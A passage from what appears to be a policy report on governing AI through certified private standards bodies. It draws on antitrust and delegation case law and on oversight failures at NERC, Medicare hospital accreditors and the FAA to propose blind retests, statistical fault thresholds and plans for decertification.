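| The private body imposes a penalty that takes effect before the regulator reviews it. | Contested, and especially risky if the penalty shuts a developer out of the market |
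| Only the private body can enforce the rules. | Very risky while the racing dispute remains unsettled |
| A majority of developers can bind the rest without an agency's approval. | Unconstitutional under *Carter Coal* |

Voluntary schemes raise fewer constitutional problems because the private body has no government power over developers that stay out. California's SB 813 is voluntary, so it is fairly safe from constitutional challenge.

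A scheme that is formally voluntary can still be compulsory in practice. If the law required every cloud provider to refuse uncertified models, most developers would have to get certified. A rule that federal agencies may buy only certified models would put less pressure on developers, because they could still sell uncertified models to everyone else.

### Antitrust law

Voluntary schemes are more exposed to antitrust law, because the companies that agree on a standard are usually competitors and no statute requires them to cooperate.

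In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a private electrical code that many local governments adopted as law. They and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against allowing plastic conduit. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the steel companies weren't immune from antitrust law. An open-weight developer could bring a similar case if its rivals filled a standards committee with their supporters to pass a monitoring rule that the developer couldn't follow.

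A standards body can also be liable for what its volunteers do. In 1982 the Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers responsible after people connected with one manufacturer used the society's procedures to suggest that a competitor's boiler safety device was dangerous. Congress later reduced this risk for standards organizations. Courts must now weigh the benefits of an organization's standards work against its harm to competition, and an organization that has notified the authorities of that work owes actual damages rather than triple damages. These protections don't cover the companies that take part in the work.

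The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Agreeing on a common method for measuring uplift is unlikely to cause trouble, since it lets buyers and regulators compare models. Agreeing not to release any model until it passes a common test is riskier, because it limits what the companies sell. Companies should also avoid discussing prices and planned release dates with each other.

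Government supervision doesn't automatically remove the antitrust risk, so Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception. In the meantime, he suggests a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would give participants a defense against antitrust claims. But the attorney general would first have to find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.

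State certification may not be enough to protect a private body from antitrust liability either. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), practicing dentists controlled a state board that drove cheaper teeth-whitening services out of the market. The Supreme Court denied the board antitrust immunity because the state hadn't actively supervised it. If California gave similar power to a body that AI companies controlled, state officials would have to review the body's decisions for it to be immune.

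### European limits

The European Union's limits on delegation go back to *Meroni* (1958), a case in which a European authority had let private bodies run a scheme that charged steel companies to subsidize imported scrap metal. The Court of Justice held that the authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under close supervision, but not broad discretion over policy. Under that principle, a private committee can safely decide how to measure an AI system's error rate. Letting it decide how many errors are acceptable in a system that screens job applicants is harder to justify, unless the European Commission checks that choice carefully before giving the standard legal effect.

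*James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016) began when stone beneath a youth center in Dublin swelled and damaged the building. The dispute partly concerned a European standard for such stone. The EU Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard because the standard was part of EU law, even though a private organization had written it. The Commission had requested the standard, supervised the process and published the reference that gave it legal effect. European AI standards will go through the same process, so companies will be able to ask courts to interpret them.

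People also have a strong claim to read a standard that is part of the law. Two non-profits asked the Commission for copies of toy safety standards that private organizations normally sell. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v. Commission* (2024), the Court held that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. Such disclosure could reduce standards organizations' sales income, so a regime that relied on these organizations might need another way to fund them.

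For a pathogen test, free access could also conflict with the need to keep the questions secret. The standards body can avoid most of this conflict by publishing the sample size, scoring rules and threshold in the standard and keeping the questions in a separate file. The Commission could refuse requests for that file under the public security exception in EU law, which applies even when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

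## Checking the certified body and withdrawing trust

A regulator with the legal power to overrule or remove a certified body still needs evidence to know when to do so. Grounds for suspension, such as those in California's SB 813, do little good if nobody collects that evidence. Regulators of electricity, hospitals and aircraft have relied on outside checkers for decades, and all three have found out late that a checker had missed something serious.

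### Cold weather and physical security on the grid

In February 2011, freezing weather knocked out power plants across Texas and the Southwest, and grid operators cut power to millions of customers. NERC started work on a cold-weather standard but later dropped it. First and Faugust (2025), in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, trace the decision to a July 2013 report by a NERC committee. The committee ranked extreme weather as a "low priority" and concluded that voluntary guidelines had dealt with the problem. First and Faugust are FERC lawyers writing in a personal capacity, and their article mostly defends the system, but they call the decision perhaps one of NERC's most regrettable missteps.

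Another cold spell in 2014 led to more guidelines and training, but NERC began a new standards project only after a third cold spell in 2018. As of 2019, one in three generator owners and operators in one survey still had no provisions for winter. The storm of February 2021 then forced the largest controlled power cut in American history, and hundreds of people died.

| Date | Step toward a mandatory standard |
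|---|---|
| June 2021 | NERC files its first cold-weather standards, which require plant owners to prepare plans, inspect equipment and train staff. FERC approves them in August. |
| 2023 | FERC approves a second set but orders about half a dozen changes within 12 months. |
| June 2024 | FERC approves the next version and orders more changes. |
| April 2025 | NERC files a third version, known as EOP-012-3. |
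| October 2025 | The third version takes effect, more than 14 years after the 2011 outages. |

The changes FERC ordered in 2023 show how weak the second set of standards was. Owners could exempt themselves from protecting a plant against the cold for technical, commercial or operational reasons, and nobody had to review the claim. Owners had 60 months to protect existing plants. If a plant was found unable to withstand the cold, there was no deadline for fixing it.

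FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* (2024) came four months after NERC filed that version. FERC gave NERC nine months for the next revision, in which NERC had to start reviewing every exemption, according to Achey (2025). NERC got a short extension and met the new deadline. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025) finally approved a version without ordering further changes to the text. NERC must now report every two years on whether the standard works and whether enforcers apply it consistently, according to FERC's *Reliability Standard Updates* (2025). An AI regulator should attach the same duty to every standard it approves, but require the reports much more often.

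NERC moved much faster on physical security. In April 2013, unidentified gunmen shot at a substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. On March 7, 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to file a standard for protecting critical sites. NERC filed one in 77 days, and FERC approved it that November.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the physical-security standard mostly told owners to identify critical sites, assess the threats and write plans. Deciding how much cold a plant must withstand is harder, and complying costs the owner more. But the biggest difference was that FERC ordered the physical-security standard, while it waited for the cold-weather one. First and Faugust infer that FERC orders a new standard when a threat is serious and NERC seems unlikely to deal with it in time. Cold weather met both conditions by 2014 at the latest, so FERC shares the blame for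 the delay.

Industry voting was probably an obstacle too. After the 2010 dispute, NERC adopted a rule that lets its board step in when the normal process doesn't produce what FERC ordered. The board can, for example, hold a technical conference and then a ballot that needs 60% approval instead of two-thirds. It first used the rule in 2024, for standards on solar, wind and battery plants, and used it again in 2025 to finish the third version of the cold-weather standard.

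### The argument over NERC

Macey, Welton and Wiseman argue in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* that self-regulation suited the grid of the past but does not suit today's. They think self-regulation works when the industry has the expertise, has reasons to police itself, and wants roughly what the public wants.

Regulated monopolies once met these conditions fairly well. A utility could charge its customers for reliability improvements and earn a profit on the investment. It also watched neighboring utilities, because their failures could black out its own territory. When an outage occurred, regulators knew which company was responsible.

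Competition weakened all of this. Many power plants now belong to companies that can't automatically pass on the cost of winter protection, and any of a dozen parties might be to blame for an outage. Macey and colleagues still consider expertise the best argument for NERC. But they note that much of this expertise comes from companies that own conventional power plants, and that NERC relies on market participants for most of its data and modeling. They think this biases NERC toward existing plants and against newer options such as batteries and flexible demand. They want more direct government oversight.

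First and Faugust think the system has adapted under firm supervision. By 2016 NERC reported that it had dealt with 773 of FERC's instructions on standards and had 46 left. It also removed requirements that had become useless, including 34 in one round and about 70 in another, something few regulators manage. First and Faugust expect the system to handle future problems the way it has handled cold weather, addressing them thoroughly, "if not efficiently", over repeated rounds.

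The cold-weather record supports the critics on speed, but it is weaker evidence that the industry captured NERC. Plant owners had money at stake, and some later argued that they shouldn't have to comply until they had a way to recover their costs. However, the committee that ranked extreme weather low may have misjudged a rare event, and FERC, which had no plants to protect, didn't act either. An AI regulator would face the same practical problem in either case, because the public is as exposed when a standards body is honestly wrong for ten years as when it is captured.

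FERC's regular review of NERC didn't prevent the mistake. NERC's certification has no expiry date, but NERC must assess its own performance every five years and submit the result to FERC. FERC accepted one such assessment in 2014, the year after NERC's committee dismissed extreme weather.

### How Medicare rechecks hospital inspectors

American hospitals must meet federal health and safety conditions before Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, will pay them. A hospital can have a state agency inspect it or pay a private accreditor to do so. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) approves accreditors for up to six years and requires their standards to be at least as strict as Medicare's. When an approved accreditor accredits a hospital, CMS "deems" the hospital to have met the conditions, and the state stops inspecting it routinely. CMS's *Medicare Program;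 Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) describes this procedure. About 82% of Medicare's hospitals qualified through accreditation in 2021.

To check the accreditors, CMS used to send state inspectors to a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. These inspectors didn't know what the accreditor had found. CMS counted the accreditor's inspection as a miss if the state inspectors found a serious deficiency, meaning a failure to meet an entire federal condition, and the accreditor had reported nothing comparable. The latest results appear in CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025).

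| Hospital rechecks | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2020, to early March |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals rechecked | 99 | 40 |
| State inspectors found a serious deficiency | 48 | 19 |
| Accreditor had missed at least one | 42 | 18 |
| Misses as a share of all rechecks | 42% | 45% |
| Misses as a share of hospitals with a serious deficiency | 88% | 95% |

The 42% and 45% figures, which CMS publishes, include hospitals with no serious deficiencies for an accreditor to miss. The last row is therefore a better guide to how often accreditors catch every serious deficiency.

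An inspection counts as a miss if the accreditor overlooks even one deficiency, so neither percentage is the share of deficiencies missed. In 2020, the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, had an official miss rate of 100% for psychiatric hospitals, although it had caught some of the problems at each of the five that the states rechecked. Some of the deficiencies counted as missed may also have arisen in the 60 days between the accreditor's visit and the state's.

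Many of the missed problems concerned buildings, including fire safety, but not all of them did. In 2019, the Joint Commission missed a serious health and safety problem in 31% of its rechecked hospitals and a serious building problem in 23%.

CMS also scored accreditors on things like sending complete letters and keeping their data up to date, and they got between 85% and 99%. In 2020 CMS recognized that these measures were administrative and didn't show whether accreditors inspected well. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake, because counting reports filed on time is much cheaper than repeating a test.

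CMS stopped the rechecks in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never brought them back in their old form. It still accepts accreditors' decisions, although the newest public figures on what accreditors miss are more than six years old.

A CMS rule published in June 2026, which takes effect a year later, replaces the second inspection with direct observation. Government inspectors will accompany the accreditor's team and score its work. This removes the 60-day gap and spares the hospital a second visit. However, people usually work more carefully when someone is grading them, so the scores may overstate the quality of ordinary inspections.

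The new rule also addresses some abuses by accreditors. According to a CMS memo (2026), some accreditors warned facilities of inspections or let them choose periods when no inspection would take place. Some sold mock inspections to the facilities they accredited. According to a CMS fact sheet (2026), some facilities also kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them over quality and safety. The rule restricts consulting and will require accreditors that score badly to publish a plan to improve.

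### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers certify parts of their employers' designs on its behalf. This is closer to letting an AI developer approve its own model than to certifying an independent body, but the reasons were the same. The FAA had too few engineers, and the manufacturers knew more about their aircraft.

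Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change.

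An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people. The panel also found signs that Boeing had unduly pressured employees acting for the FAA.

A House committee reported in September 2020 that, in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees with delegated authority said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, for example over how to protect the rudder cables from debris if an engine broke apart. Hiring experts therefore isn't enough if their managers can overrule them without giving a technical reason.

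Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and assign advisers to them.
- Manufacturers face fines for interfering with those employees, who can speak directly to the FAA.
- On critical systems, the FAA generally can't delegate a finding until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.
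- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including software that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input.
- The act authorized money to recruit and retain technical staff.

In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing had reorganized its delegated unit in a way that reduced but didn't eliminate opportunities for retaliation. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. The accident suggests that tighter rules on delegation can't make up for poor quality control at the manufacturer, though it doesn't show that the design reforms failed, since the fault was in manufacturing.

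### Dependence, slow revision and lost skill

Hospitals pay their accreditors, and Boeing paid the people who certified its designs. Neither case proves that these payments caused the inspectors' errors, because nobody knows how the same inspectors would have behaved if someone else had paid them.

The best evidence on that question comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment on 473 factories, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this system for a random half. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so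 it can't show how much the rechecks would have achieved alone, but it strongly supports combining them with central funding.

Trade associations can also influence a certified body. The Department of Education reports that ties between college accreditors and affiliated trade groups have sometimes contributed to inflated credentials and monopolies over professional standards. Its planned rules would ban accreditors from sharing staff, offices or computer systems with such groups. An AI standards body that grew out of the Frontier Model Forum would need a similar separation from the Forum.

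Revision is slow because a body that has issued guidelines can point to them as proof that it has dealt with a problem, as NERC did after 2011, and nobody then has to decide whether the guidelines worked. The remedy is a deadline that runs from the date of the incident instead of the date someone decides the incident matters.

The regulator's loss of skill is probably the hardest of the three to reverse, because each step toward it saves money. An agency delegates a task, stops hiring people who can do it, and eventually can't tell whether the delegate does it well. An AI regulator should therefore keep running some complete tests itself every year, including at least one for each type of risk, even if certified evaluators could do them more cheaply.

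### A checking routine for AI

In a blind retest, the regulator picks approvals at random and has a separate team repeat the tests. The team doesn't know the original results, and the evaluators don't know in advance which of their approvals it will recheck. This method suits AI better than hospitals because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model, its filters and its settings, so nothing need change between the two tests. The law should require developers to keep that copy.

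Some tests, such as a biology trial with hundreds of participants, are too expensive to repeat often. For these, the regulator could have new experts score the original plans and repeat only an occasional trial in full. It should also retest some models that failed, or it won't notice when a test is too strict.

The regulator has to define a fault before it starts checking. If a test of a chatbot's filters allows at most one harmful answer in 5,000 attempts, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.03%, well below the 0.1% limit, would fail a repeat of the test about 44% of the time by chance. A different result is therefore not a fault in itself. The regulator could count a fault only when the retest shows that the chatbot exceeds the limit, for example with 12 or more harmful answers.

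**Comparing evaluators.** The regulator gives the same model to several evaluators, because their ordinary pass rates might differ only because some have safer clients. If one evaluator passes a model that the others fail, that evaluator is probably at fault. If all of them pass a model that the regulator knows to be dangerous, the standard is probably flawed, and the regulator should raise this with the standards body.

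After a serious incident or a near miss, investigators ask whether the test covered what happened, whether anyone had warned of it, and how long the standard took to reflect the warning. The standards body then has a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to file a revision or explain publicly why none is needed. If it does neither, the regulator orders a revision.

The investigators should be independent of both the standards body and the regulator, because either may have made the mistake. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes separately from the FAA. On the electric grid, by contrast, staff from NERC, the standards body, helped write the official report on the 2021 outages.

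**Periodic recertification.** The standards body has to reapply every three years or so. The regulator should base its decision mainly on evidence the body didn't produce, including the retests, the comparisons and how long the body took to revise its standards after incidents. A self-assessment like NERC's can supplement this evidence but shouldn't replace it.

The regulator also needs protected funding for these checks, since they are easy to cut in an emergency and hard to restart. As a safeguard, any presumption in a method's favor could end if the regulator hasn't retested the method for a year. This would penalize a standards body for the regulator's neglect, but only mildly, because the regulator would still give the body's judgment due weight. It would also give the body a good reason to complain when retests stopped.

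### Eight faults in a hundred

If the regulator retests 100 randomly chosen approvals that used one method and finds that 8 were wrong, the best estimate of the true fault rate is 8%. Another random sample might have contained 5 faults or 12. The regulator would see 8 or more faults only about 5% of the time if the true rate were 4%, and 8 or fewer only about 3% of the time if it were 15%. The standard 95% range is therefore roughly 4% to 15%.

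The law or the regulator should set a limit beforehand and state what happens above and below it, because the standards body will say the true rate may be as low as 4% and its critics that it may be as high as 15%.

With a limit of 10%, the rule might be as follows:

| Faults in 100 random retests | What the regulator can conclude with 95% confidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The true rate is below 10%. | The presumption that the method is reliable continues. |
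| 5 to 16 | The true rate could be above or below 10%. | The presumption ends, and the regulator gives the method only due weight. |
| 17 or more | The true rate is above 10%. | The regulator suspends the method, and a pass no longer counts. |

Eight faults would move the method one step down the scale of deference. The regulator would then examine the data behind a pass before accepting it, instead of presuming that the result was right. It would still presume that results from the body's other methods were right, where it had done so before. The body could regain the presumption for the faulty method by correcting it and having at most four faults in a new sample of 100.

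Under this rule, uncertainty counts against the standards body. A method with a true fault rate of 5%, half the limit, would still lose its presumption more than half the time. That is harsh, but losing the presumption only means closer review. A larger sample would be fairer to everyone. With 32 faults in 400 retests, the observed rate is still 8%, but the range narrows to about 6 to 11%.

A frontier AI regulator may struggle to find even 100 approvals. If five developers each released a model every two months, with three tests per model, they would produce 90 a year. Several would involve the same model or closely related ones, so an error in one might also appear in the others. The regulator would then learn less from 100 approvals than from 100 independent ones.

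A 10% limit would also be too high for the most dangerous capabilities. The regulator can set a lower one, but even a perfect record in 100 retests would show only that the rate was below about 3%. If even one model known to be dangerous passes a pathogen test, that should rebut the presumption, whatever the overall rate.

The calculation works only if the regulator chooses approvals at random. Retesting the ones it finds suspicious will probably catch more faults, but the regulator can't use those results to estimate the overall fault rate.

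### Removing a body that has no substitute

FERC has never decertified NERC and would have no replacement if it did. An AI standards body would soon be just as hard to decertify if it employed most of the people who knew how to write the tests.

Allowing competitors doesn't automatically solve this. In 2008 Congress ended the Joint Commission's special status in Medicare law, so it had to apply for approval like other accreditors. In 2021 it still accredited about 83% of the hospitals that qualified for Medicare through accreditation. CMS would find it hard to withdraw the Commission's approval, because states would then have thousands more hospitals to inspect.

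College accreditation offers a rare example of a regulator removing a major body. In 2016 the US Department of Education withdrew recognition from the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools, which had accredited campuses of Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit chain that collapsed in 2015. In 2018 a judge sent the decision back to the department because it had not considered relevant evidence, and a new administration restored the council's recognition. The next administration removed it for good in August 2022. Although other accreditors existed and colleges had 18 months to find one, the removal took about six years and depended heavily on who was in office.

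The Department of Education's *Regulatory Guidance Relating to the Criteria and Process for Initial Recognition* now aims to make it easier for new accreditors to enter and to promote competition. A proposed rule in the Federal Register would drop a two-year requirement for new agencies and add closer review of those whose failure would cost taxpayers most. The closer review would suit AI, because a regulator should check a body most carefully when it would be hardest to replace. Easier entry is riskier, since bodies could compete by lowering their standards.

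The FAA took a more practical approach by taking back one task at a time. In November 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft and began issuing them all itself. In September 2025 it returned part of the job, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA could take over the work because it still had inspectors who knew how to do it, and alternating weeks let it compare Boeing's work with its own.

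An AI regulator could also prepare for having to suspend a standards body. Standards the regulator had already approved could stay in force, because their authority comes from the regulator. The secret test questions would be a bigger problem, because they go out of date within months and a suspended body might refuse to hand them over or write new ones. The certification agreement should therefore give the regulator a current copy of the question pools, the grading software and the results on known models, with the right to use and change them. It should also let the regulator hire the body's technical staff or appoint temporary managers without the board's consent.

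The regulator would also need a second organization that could take over. It could pay one to write a small share of the standards every year, perhaps a tenth, so that the organization kept the staff and experience to do more. This would cost more than relying on a single body, and the two might disagree about methods, but the first body would have much more reason to take a warning seriously if another were ready to replace it.
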